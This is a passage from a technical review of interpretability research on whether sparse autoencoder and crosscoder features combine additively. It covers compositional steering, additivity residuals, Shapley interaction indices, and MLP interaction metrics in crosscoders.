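If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, the rate in the last row should be about the product of the two rates above it. For countries, this product is 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, very close to the observed 90%. For translation, it is 74%, and changing both worked less often than that. For verbs, the product is 11% and the observed average is 19%, but results varied widely with the target transformation. Changing both the verb and the transformation succeeded in 79% of cases when the target was the first letter, in 16% for capitalisation, and in 2% or fewer for synonyms, antonyms and past tense.

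Deng and colleagues think synonyms and antonyms fail because they have no single right answer and depend heavily on context. Past tense applies to every verb, so a special group of features that promotes past-tense forms might help the model little. The researchers suspect attention heads handle such relations better.

The failures also differed by task. In the country task, the model usually gave the right type of answer, such as a capital city, but for the wrong country. In the translation task, it usually gave another word in the right language. When the researchers tried to change both parts of a verb question, most failures were nonsense, such as one repeated token. This suggests that the components were disrupting the model instead of giving it a new instruction.

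Some failures combined the old question with the new one. When the researchers asked for an antonym of "break" and steered the model towards the capitalised form of "include", it answered "Exclude", the capitalised antonym of "include". When they steered it from translating "fish" to translating "here", it gave the Spanish and German words for "sea". They suggest that other features related to water stayed active after they removed the fish component. These are anecdotes, but they show how an unedited part of the prompt can alter the result of a combination.

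Deng and colleagues checked whether the components were specific by ablating them and testing the model on other tasks. Ablating the country-task components left accuracy at 100% on the other country questions and on the verb task, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the verb components lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, so those components affected more than the verbs and transformations they were meant to represent.

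The researchers also tried the method on translation with transcoders, but it succeeded in changing the language only 27% of the time. For some prompts, ablating essentially all of the most active transcoder features didn't change the answer. The researchers attribute this at least partly to information in the reconstruction error. Step 3, which filters out frequently active features, may also discard something important, because ablating those features made the output incoherent in preliminary tests.

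### How much the success rates show

The country results are good evidence that the model can use some groups of features in new combinations. Nobody trained the components to produce "Abuja" from a question about China's currency, and the steering questions used a different format from the prompts that supplied the features. However, the task is close to a best case, since every answer depends on exactly two parts and the model already knows all the answers. The verb results show that features don't always combine this well, even when a question has only two parts.

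Success also depends heavily on the amplification strength, α. Deng and colleagues tried 20 values of α and kept the one with the highest success rate. When they changed only the country, success was 96% at an α of 0.10 but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Predicting the answer therefore requires knowing how strongly the features are amplified, as well as which features they are. To change both the country and the relation, the researchers searched again around the values that had worked best separately, and success reached 90%. Using the separate values unchanged gave 85%, which is arguably the fairer measure of how well the separate results predict the combined one.

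The researchers also report success on the same questions they used to choose α. This is probably a small problem with so few settings to choose from, but other work has been stricter. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) reserves 20% of its tests for the final evaluation. In those tests, changing the features for a city's country must change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the continent. One test in the suite of Karvonen and colleagues similarly tries to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

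The criterion for success in the country task is also fairly loose. The model generates up to five tokens, and the output generally counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere. Steering from China's language to Nigeria's capital made "Lagos" the most likely next token, at 73%, with "Abuja" at 23%. The full output named both cities and evidently counted as a success, since the reported rate for Nigeria's capital is 100%. Starting from China's currency, the same target gave "Abuja" 70% and "Lagos" 25%. Both cases count as successes, but the difference in probabilities shows that the original question still had a large effect, even though the researchers had ablated both of its components.

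A correct compound answer also doesn't show whether the two components' effects add. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that amplifying Nigeria raises the logits of "Abuja", "Lagos" and "Naira" by 4 each, while amplifying "capital" raises those of "Abuja" and "Beijing" by 4 and that of "Lagos" by 2. If the effects add, "Abuja" gains 8, "Lagos" 6 and the others 4, so "Abuja" can become the top answer without any step that looks up Nigeria's capital. A model that does look it up could give the same answer. To distinguish these cases, we need an additivity test like the one Ma and colleagues apply to individual SAE features.

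## Testing whether the effects of features add up

To measure additivity directly, Ma and colleagues take one prompt at a time, remove many different subsets of its active features, and check how well a sum of separate contributions accounts for the results.

### Removing random subsets

The test uses one layer and one token position. Ma and colleagues run the SAE there and select the 16 most active features. Feature i contributes fᵢdᵢ to the activation h, which is its strength times its direction. For any subset S of the 16, the researchers subtract the contributions of the selected features outside S,

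h(S) = h − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over the selected features not in S)

and run the rest of the model from there. The response g(S) is one number that measures some behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". With 16 features, there are 65,536 subsets, each with its own response.

Everything else in h stays unchanged, including the reconstruction error and the less active features, so keeping all 16 features reproduces the original model exactly. If the researchers had instead built the activation from the kept features alone, keeping all 16 would have tested an incomplete reconstruction rather than the model.

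### The additivity residual

An additive model of the responses consists of a constant and one number per feature. Its prediction for S is the constant plus the numbers for the features in S. An order-r approximation extends this by giving every set of up to r features its own number, which counts only when S contains the whole set:

a(S) = sum of θ_B over all sets B within S that have at most r features

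The number for the empty set is the constant. With 16 features, the additive model (r = 1) has 17 numbers and the model with pairs (r = 2) has 137.

The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variance in the responses that the best approximation of a given order leaves unexplained:

SAR(r) = (average of (g(S) − a(S))²) / (variance of g(S))

Here a is the order-r approximation with the smallest squared error, averaged over all subsets with equal weight. SAR(1) is 0 if an additive model fits perfectly and 1 if it does no better than always predicting the average response.

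Suppose there are only two features, A and B, and the response is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both. The average response is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. The best additive model has a constant of −0.5 and gives each feature a value of 2:

| Features kept | Response | Additive model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
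| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Every squared error is 0.25, so the residual is 0.25/2.25, or 1/9. The additive model explains about 89% of the variance.

For comparison, the "and" unit from the first section and an "or" unit both have a residual of 1/3. A unit that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on has a residual of 1, because each input raises the response as often as it lowers it.

### Fitted effects are not single effects

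The effects of A and B can be far from additive even when the residual is only 1/9. Adding either feature alone raises the response by 1, so the sum of these effects predicts a response of 2 with both features, but the true response is 4. Summing the effects of removing each feature from the full set overestimates the combined effect instead. Each removal lowers the response by 3, so the sum predicts that removing both would lower it from 4 to −2, but it actually falls to 0.

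The additive model gives A a value of 2, the average of A's effect without B (1) and with B (3). A low residual therefore means that an additive model does well once fitted to many subsets, not that effects measured one at a time add up. Most published feature effects are measured one at a time.

The effect of removing several components together can differ greatly from the sum of their individual effects. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. The model's logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

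Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that no score based on each head's behaviour in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

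*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* identifies a different problem with removing SAE features one at a time. In many models, one direction accounts for most of the variance in the residual stream, and an SAE may reconstruct it with dozens of features that also point partly in other directions. Those other parts can cancel each other, so removing one feature does damage by breaking the cancellation. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%. In the four models the researchers tested, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction still caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

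A feature that looks important on its own may get much of its effect from the features around it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another SAE that differed only in its random initialization.

### What the residual has to do with interactions

The residual has an exact relationship to interactions. Take two features, i and j, and a background T, meaning the set of other features that remain in place. The interaction of i and j on this background is

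Δ(T) = g(T with i and j) − g(T with i) − g(T with j) + g(T)

which is zero if the effect of i is the same with and without j. In the example, the background is empty and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0, or 2.

Ma and colleagues prove that, when all subsets have equal weight, adding pairs to the model lowers the residual by

SAR(1) − SAR(2) = (sum over all pairs of (average of Δ over backgrounds)²) / (16 × variance of g)

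In the example, this is 4 / (16 × 2.25), or 1/9, so pairs account for the whole residual. Triples and larger sets contribute similar terms, with 64 in place of 16 for triples, 256 for sets of four, and so on. SAR(1) is the sum of all these terms.

We can code each feature as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, then multiply the codes of the features in each set. Across all combinations of present and absent features, the products for different sets are uncorrelated, so the variance of g splits into one part per set. An additive model can capture only the parts for single features, so the variance left over is the sum of the parts for pairs and larger sets.

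The mathematics is standard. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for training data, where the subsets are subsets of training examples and the response is the trained model's performance on a test example. The paper also describes simple cases in which adding up individual effects misestimates a group's effect by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

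A small pair term can hide pairs of features that interact strongly but in opposite ways in different contexts, because the term averages each pair's interaction over backgrounds. Suppose A and B have an interaction of 1 when a third feature, C, is absent and −1 when C is present. The average is zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the formula above. SAR(1) still detects the interaction, but as a three-way one. Its size is −2, the change in the pair's interaction when C is added. It contributes (−2)²/64, or 1/16, to the unexplained variance, as much as a constant interaction of 1 between A and B would (1²/16). The formula also squares each interaction, so the residual can't show whether features mostly reinforce or mostly suppress each other.

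### Shapley values and interaction indices

Game theorists have studied the same problem with players who form coalitions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the main ways of dividing a coalition's value among its players. The best known is the Shapley value, the amount a player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders the players could join in. In the example, A adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2. The Shapley values of A and B sum to 4, the response with both.

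Four natural requirements single out the Shapley value for individual players: linearity, symmetry, zero for players that change nothing, and values that sum to the total. Tsai and colleagues point out that these requirements no longer single out one answer when pairs also get scores, so there are several competing indices:

- The Shapley interaction index averages Δ over backgrounds, with weights that depend on the size of the background. In the example, it gives A, B and the pair 2 each, which sums to 6 when there is only 4 to divide.
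- The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background equal weight. The average in Ma and colleagues' formula is this index.
- The Shapley-Taylor index assigns interactions among many players to the largest sets that get scores, which in Tsai and colleagues' view favours those sets too much.
- Faith-Shap, their own proposal, uses the coefficients of the best weighted fit. In the example, it gives 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to the pair, which sums to 4.

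These indices measure how much each pair matters, whereas the additivity residual measures how much an additive description misses overall. The scores for single features and pairs aren't enough to compute the residual, because it also depends on interactions among larger sets. Shapley weighting also doesn't allow the variance to be split up as above, because it makes the presence of one feature correlate with the presence of others, so the parts overlap.

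### Two guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that a low residual limits how badly the fitted model can rank subsets. Each randomly drawn pair of subsets gets a penalty equal to the squared difference between their true responses if the model predicts the wrong order or a tie, and zero otherwise. The ordering error is the average penalty divided by twice the variance of g. It is never larger than the residual, because two predictions can only be in the wrong order if their errors differ by at least the true difference between the responses.

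Because of the weighting, reversing the order of two nearly equal subsets adds little to the ordering error. The guarantee is also loose. In the example, the additive model ranks every subset correctly, so the ordering error is 0 even though the residual is 1/9. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments on language models, the ordering error was roughly 20 to 90 times smaller than the residual.

Effects are also guaranteed to add in the case from the first section, where everything between the edited activation and the response is affine. Keeping feature i then adds w · fᵢdᵢ for some fixed vector w, whatever else is present, so the residual is zero. As a check, the researchers replaced the rest of the model with a linear function of the edited activation, and the median residual was never above 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. A positive residual therefore proves that the rest of the model isn't affine over the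 tested activations. Even if the residual is zero, the rest of the model could be non-linear elsewhere.

### How additive the features are

The main experiments use three open models, each at one layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through, and six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. Ma and colleagues can't run all 65,536 subsets for every prompt, so they sample 384. They fit the model to 256 of these and calculate the residual on the other 128. The median residuals of the additive model were:

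| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Stating a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

A fitted additive model explains between 92% and 98% of the variance on a typical prompt. The median squared error was positive in all 57 settings, which included other models and layers. This is expected because an average squared error can't be negative and no transformer is affine, so the size of the error matters more than its sign.

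The researchers fit each prompt separately. After testing 256 subsets of features on a prompt, they can predict the response to other subsets on the same prompt very well. This doesn't show that a feature has the same effect on a different prompt, which someone would need to know to predict the effect of an edit before testing it. The response is also a single number, usually a difference between two logits, so the features could interact in their effects on other tokens without affecting the fit's residual.

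### How much pairs improve the predictions

Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task. The researchers' main measure is rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true responses, which is 1 if the predicted order of the test subsets is entirely correct. Mean rank fidelity rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

The additive model already ranked subsets well, and the improvement from adding pairs is easier to see when the fitted models are used to pick the test subset with the highest response. On average, the true response of the additive model's pick fell short of the best available by 2.7% of the range between the best and the worst. With pairs, the shortfall was 0.5%.

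Part of the gain could come from fitting 120 more parameters. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 triples chosen at random from the 560 possible. The model with pairs had higher rank fidelity and lower ordering error than the typical model with triples in all 18 combinations. The SAE here is linear, and the pair terms describe only how the rest of the model responds. Polynomial SAEs such as *PolySAE* (2026) instead build interactions into the SAE itself.

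In most combinations, pairs removed more than 60% of the additive model's residual. The lowest figure was 28%, for the greater-than task in Gemma-3 4B. These percentages are probably too low, because the residuals include fitting error as well as genuine interactions. For a model with k numbers fitted to n subsets, a common approximation is that fitting error multiplies the true residual by

1 + k / (n − k − 1)

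This is only 1.07 for the additive model but 2.16 for the model with pairs, so the true residual after adding pairs may be less than half the reported one. The approximation implies that the residual of the model with pairs is 3.3 times as large when the model is fitted to 160 subsets as when it is fitted to 256, which is close to the reported ratio of 3.4.

The residuals are also imprecise for individual prompts. When the researchers drew fresh subsets for the same prompts, the additive residual typically varied by about 14%, while rank fidelity varied by less than 0.5%. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any particular residual.

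### Comparison with random mixtures

Low residuals might have little to do with SAE features. If the rest of the model is close to linear in this range, any way of dividing up the activation would give nearly additive effects. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. For three contributions u, v and w, one such set of mixtures is

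(−u + 2v + 2w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3 and (2u + 2v − w)/3

which again add up to u + v + w. The researchers then kept and removed the mixtures exactly as they had the features, using eight random sets of mixtures for each of 100 prompts.

SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. The difference was small in two combinations. On the greater-than task in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0646 for the features and 0.0656 for the mixtures, and the features did better than the typical mixture on only 54% of prompts. On the "Mary" task in Gemma-3 4B, they did better on 66% of prompts. In the other 16 combinations, they did better on at least 87%.

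So the low residuals depend on the choice of features, but the comparison doesn't establish why. The SAE may have found the units that the later layers process separately, or a few features may have much larger contributions than the rest. If the response depends on only one contribution, it is automatically additive, however non-linear the model is, because keeping or removing that contribution gives just two values. Mixing spreads a large contribution over all 16 pieces, so the model receives many intermediate amounts of it and any non-linearity shows up. Random directions with the same range of sizes as the SAE features would be a useful further control.

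### Depth, size of the edit and number of features

For three of the tasks, Ma and colleagues compared the earliest and latest layers they sampled in each model. The additive residual was lower at the late layer in eight of the nine comparisons. In Mistral-7B, for example, the residual for stating a fact fell from 0.266 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where the residual rose from 0.200 to 0.256. The share that pairs could explain was higher at the late layer in all nine comparisons.

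The residuals of SAE features may fall at later layers because the features there combine more simply, or because fewer layers remain in which features can interact. The random mixtures at least partly support the second explanation, since their residuals also fell in eight of the nine comparisons. But SAE features had lower residuals than the mixtures in all 33 comparisons at matching layers, so the number of remaining layers isn't the whole explanation.

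The residual covers everything between the edited layer and the output, so it can't show where the features interact. This is one reason to measure interaction inside single MLP layers, as a crosscoder metric does. The residual also misses any interaction before the edited layer. If an earlier layer combined "acronym" and "open bracket" into a new feature, the test treats the new feature as given.

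The size of the edit matters too. On average, the test removes half of a token's 16 strongest features, which probably gives the model activations unlike any that real text produces. Ma and colleagues tried milder versions on nine combinations of model and task. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the additive residual in eight of them. A smooth function would show the same pattern, because it is closer to linear over a shorter range. When they instead removed a quarter of the features on average, pairs still improved the rankings in all nine.

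Selecting more features generally raised the residual. At one layer of Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 for the greater-than task, from 0.055 to 0.069 for the "Mary" task and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. An SAE often has more than 20 active features on a token, so the low residuals in the main experiments may not hold when all of a token's features are included.

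### Reconstruction quality is a poor guide

One might expect an SAE that reconstructs activations well to have features whose effects add well. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. For each prompt, they measured the SAE's reconstruction error, the additive residual and how often the additive model was wrong about whether a subset gave a higher or lower response than the full set. Across 1,800 prompts per task, the correlations with this last measure were:

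| Task | Reconstruction error | Additive residual |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The correlations in the last column partly result from the method, because the residual and the mistakes come from the same fitted model and the same test subsets. The near-zero correlations with reconstruction error are also less surprising than they look, because that error stays in the activation whichever features the researchers remove, so its size cannot directly affect the test.

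Reconstruction scores can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the single dominant direction. Ma and colleagues therefore have good reason to treat additivity as a separate property that researchers have to measure directly.

### Combined steering

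The experiments so far removed features that were already active. People also steer models by adding several directions at once, and the additive model did much worse in this case. Ma and colleagues used 16 features from *CorrSteer* (2025), which selects features whose activations during answer generation correlate with success on a task. Each feature has a fixed strength and belongs to a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30.

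The task was MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options per question. The researchers used 100 questions from each of 14 subjects and had the model answer without reasoning first. The response g(S) was the model's accuracy when steered with the features in S. They measured it for 1,024 random combinations, fitted each model to half of them and tested it on the other half:

| Model | Residual | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
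|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6424 | 0.5874 | 0.1444 |
| With pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 | 0.0606 |

The additive model explains only about 36% of the variance in accuracy, and including pairwise interactions raises this to 61%. Choosing a combination by adding up the fitted effects would therefore often give a poor result.

At least two things could explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. The steering directions are added at 16 layers, so most of them act on activations that earlier ones have already changed. Also, accuracy, unlike a logit difference, changes only when a different option gets the highest logit, so two directions that each raise the right answer's logit a little may correct the answer only when combined. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes, and it covers only one model and one set of features.

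Adding pairs raised rank fidelity in 10 of the 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry, from 0.32 to 0.71. Rank fidelity fell in the other four, with the largest drop in law, from 0.51 to 0.42. Adding pairs can't raise the residual of the best possible fit, so the increases in the residual for subjects such as law come from fitting 137 numbers to limited data. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a single answer changes its accuracy by one percentage point.

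In a smaller run with 384 combinations, the additive residual rose sharply with the number of steering features, from 0.26 for 6 features to 0.50 for 8 and 0.78 for 16. The last figure is well above the 0.64 from the main run, so these estimates are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that additive predictions are more reliable for a few steering directions than for many.

Overlapping directions cause a further difficulty. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the steering vectors for "concise" and "expert" tones had a cosine of −0.45 at one layer, so adding both partly cancels each. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both can push the model too far in their shared direction. If the computation were linear, the effects of overlapping directions would still add up. But overlap can push the activation into a range where the model is no longer close to linear,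 and a strength that works for one direction may be wrong for the combination.

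## Measuring interaction inside MLP layers with crosscoders

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interaction at single neurons inside the MLP layers, which locates it more precisely than the additivity residual of Ma and colleagues does. The measure is an error term from an attempt to use only information from a crosscoder to prove how well a model performs. The proof doesn't succeed for a whole model, partly because of this term, but the term is still a usable measure of interaction.

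### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Running a model on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is extremely long. Someone who understands how the model works can skip many of the inputs, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes using this reduction in computation to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, which is to turn the explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, then check how high the minimum is and how much computation it took.

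Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, that they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Averaged over all the models, three of the proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
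| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because a model with this structure must be right on a list of four numbers if it is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. The third proof also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of a number. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof must assume the worst case, which is why the guarantee falls. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

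Worst-case assumptions are also the method's main weakness. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, each error was small. But they couldn't explain why the errors don't reinforce each other, so they had to assume in the proof that they do. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

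A person also has to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* explores whether a crosscoder could replace that work, because the same method would then apply to any model with a crosscoder. Anthropic (2024) designed crosscoders with one set of features for all layers, so a proof can use the same features from the first layer to the last.

### Where the interaction term comes from

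Let h(l) be the model's activations after layer l, and let T be the function that the next layer applies, so that h(l) = T(h(l−1)). The crosscoder gives one strength fᵢ per feature for the whole token and a separate direction dᵢ(l) for each layer. Its reconstruction is

ĥ(l) = f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

and its error is E(l) = ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖. The proof bounds this error one layer at a time. For simplicity, the derivation leaves out the token table, the final logits and the movement of information between tokens.

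The error after layer l has two possible sources. The layer received a slightly wrong input, and even from that input it may produce something other than the crosscoder's next reconstruction. By the triangle inequality,

E(l) ≤ ‖T(h(l−1)) − T(ĥ(l−1))‖ + ‖T(ĥ(l−1)) − ĥ(l)‖

Suppose the layer never moves two inputs further apart than K times their original distance. The inherited error is then at most K times the old one:

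E(l) ≤ K · E(l−1) + ‖T(ĥ(l−1)) − ĥ(l)‖

To bound the new error, the researchers give each feature a function gᵢ(fᵢ), which stands for what the feature contributes to the layer's output by itself. It depends only on the feature's own strength. Adding and subtracting the sum of these functions gives

new error ≤ ‖T(ĥ(l−1)) − (g₁(f₁) + g₂(f₂) + …)‖ + (sum of ‖gᵢ(fᵢ) − fᵢdᵢ(l)‖ over all features)

The last sum takes little computation to check, because each part depends on a single number and can be tabulated in advance. The other term, the interaction term, is the difference between the layer's response to all the features together and the sum of their separate contributions.

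The proof gives no useful bound for a whole model. If, for illustration, K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 1, the bound is 1 after one layer, 3 after two and 1,023 after ten, even if the true error stays small. The researchers say the error terms from current crosscoders are too large for any meaningful guarantee, although their bounds within a single MLP layer are informative.

They also haven't worked out the interaction term for normalisation, and have only begun on attention. Before the softmax, the score that determines how much one token attends to another contains a term for every pair of features,

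(strength of feature i at the attending token) × (strength of feature j at the other token) × (a constant for the pair)

where the constant comes from the weights. In an example they plotted, one pair had a much larger constant than any other. If this is typical, a short list of pairs might explain much of why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out.

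### The MLP interaction metric

For an MLP layer, the researchers make a simple choice for the functions gᵢ. A neuron's input is c₁ + c₂ + … + b, where b is a constant and

cⱼ = fⱼ × (direction the neuron reads · dⱼ)

is the contribution of feature j. The feature with the largest contribution, ignoring its sign, is the dominant feature for that neuron on that token. The proof keeps the dominant feature's contribution and drops the rest. Since the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, dropping the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of their absolute contributions.

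The MLP interaction metric is each dropped feature's share of this bound. If feature i is dominant, the interaction of feature j with it at this neuron is

I(i, j) = ‖v‖ × |cⱼ| / N

where v is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream and N is a normalising factor, based on the size of the residual stream, that makes layers comparable. In words, the metric is the size of the other feature's input multiplied by how strongly the neuron writes. The dominant feature's own strength doesn't enter the formula.

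The dominant share, a related measure, is the dominant feature's fraction of a neuron's total absolute input. If three features contribute 3, 1 and 1, the dominant share is 3/5, or 60%, and the two smaller inputs count as interaction.

### Training crosscoders for less interaction

Most of the experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories from instructions. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on each token, and reconstructs the activations at 17 places before and after the attention and MLP layers. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature's share of a neuron's input averaged 30%, so most of the input typically came from other features.

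The researchers then trained crosscoders with an added penalty,

λ × (average of |cⱼ| over all non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens)

where λ sets its strength. The language model itself stayed the same, and only the features changed.

| Penalty | Dominant share | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| Moderate | 60% | almost none |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
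| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

The penalised crosscoders are called computationally sparse. GPT-4o's labels for their features were about as accurate as its labels for features trained without the penalty. With λ = 1,000, another run of GPT-4o used a label to recognise 88% of the tokens that activated the feature most and 92% of the tokens that didn't, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

A high share of the input doesn't guarantee that the dominant feature matters for the model's predictions, so the researchers also ran ablations. At each neuron and token, they removed the dominant feature, the second-largest or everything except the dominant one, and calculated the loss recovered. These are the results for the second MLP layer:

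- In the standard crosscoder, removing the dominant feature did three times as much damage as removing the second-largest. With λ = 200 it did eight times as much.
- With λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered the loss recovered by 0.38, while removing the second-largest lowered it by 0.01.
- Keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction with λ = 200, but only 10% without a penalty.

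The increase from 10% to 63% is large, but predicting the layer's output may still take more than one feature per token. Each neuron has its own dominant feature, so all of the roughly 20 active features could affect the output through different neurons. Which feature dominates a neuron also depends on which others are active, so predicting that neuron's output requires comparing all the active features, even if only one is then used.

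Stronger penalties also degrade the reconstruction more than the reconstruction loss indicates. With λ = 1,000, that loss is only 20% higher than a standard crosscoder's, but the full reconstruction in the second layer recovers only half as much of the model's loss. The two measures can differ because the reconstruction loss measures squared errors in the activations, and some of these errors affect the model's predictions much more than others. A penalty of 200 looks like the better compromise for explaining the model's outputs with these features.

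### The decline with depth

Even with all features in place, the loss recovered fell from above 0.9 in the first MLP layer to 0.13 in the last. Every trained crosscoder showed this decline. Findings about interaction in the last layer therefore describe features that preserve the model's performance little better than deleting the layer would.

This decline looks like the growth in error that the proof allows for, but it could partly reflect how loss recovered is calculated, which is relative to the increase in loss from zeroing the layer. If a reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 and zeroing the layer raises it by 2, the loss recovered is 0.9. If zeroing the layer raises the loss by only 0.23, the same reconstruction scores 0.13. Later layers could therefore score worse partly because the model depends on them less. The raw increases in loss at each layer would show how much of the decline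 comes from worse reconstruction.

### Does the metric measure interaction?

The metric counts every non-dominant input as interaction, including inputs that simply add. A ReLU neuron that stays above zero is linear, so its inputs can't interact there, however many features contribute. The following made-up examples use ReLU neurons with ‖v‖ and N both equal to 1. In each, the dominant share is 60% and the metric totals 2:

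| Contributions | Constant b | Output with all three | Sum of separate outputs | True interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

In the first row, the effects are perfectly additive. In the second, the two small inputs have no effect on their own, but each adds 1 once the large input has brought the neuron above zero. In the third, the small inputs suppress an output that the large input would otherwise produce. The metric doesn't distinguish between these cases.

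It measures the maximum possible error from explaining each neuron by one feature. That is a reasonable thing to measure for a short proof, but it doesn't test whether the features' effects add up. The drop to 10% when only the dominant feature remains isn't evidence of interaction either, because removing 70% of the input from a perfectly linear neuron would also cause a large drop.

The researchers respond with a comparison to the Shapley-Taylor index, which does separate the cases. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines a single feature's score as its effect when added alone, if pairs are the largest sets scored. A pair's score is then the interaction Δ from the previous section, averaged over the orders in which all the features could be added. All the scores sum to the total effect, so the pair scores in the table sum to 0, 2 and −2,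 the values in the last column.

Exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, while the metric's cost grows only in proportion to it. The researchers therefore estimated the index from a sample of orders, with their own program, which ran over 100 times faster than a standard one and agreed with it to within 1%. They report two results:

- Ablations that used the index to decide what to remove gave a similar pattern to those that used the metric.
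- The penalty shifted the neurons' output from the pair scores to the single-feature scores.

The shift is the more convincing result because it means that training against the metric also reduced interaction in the stricter sense. This is expected mathematically, since the true interaction at a ReLU neuron can't be larger than the sum of the non-dominant inputs. A value near zero on the metric therefore rules out a large interaction, though a high value doesn't establish one. The similar ablation results are weaker support, because removing a feature that supplies most of a neuron's input will do the most damage under either method. Neither result establishes that the metric ranks individual pairs correctly.

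*Interactions between crosscoder features* also proposes a more general metric. It uses Shapley-Taylor pair scores among the few largest features at each neuron and counts only the remaining inputs in full. In the first row of the table, including the two largest features would lower the total from 2 to 1, and including all three would lower it to 0. This would correct much of the overcounting, but the computation required would rise steeply with the number of features included.

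### Pairs and clusters

To find which features interact most, the researchers calculated the metric on 10,000 tokens and averaged it for each pair over the tokens where it wasn't zero. With λ = 1,000, the top pair was a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". The second was a pair of comma features, one for commas after "One day" and one for commas before "Then". The researchers contrast these pairs with pairs that have similar directions, which are mostly near-duplicates, and argue that the metric captures a broader kind of relationship. But the top pair is also among the 20 most similar pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.90.

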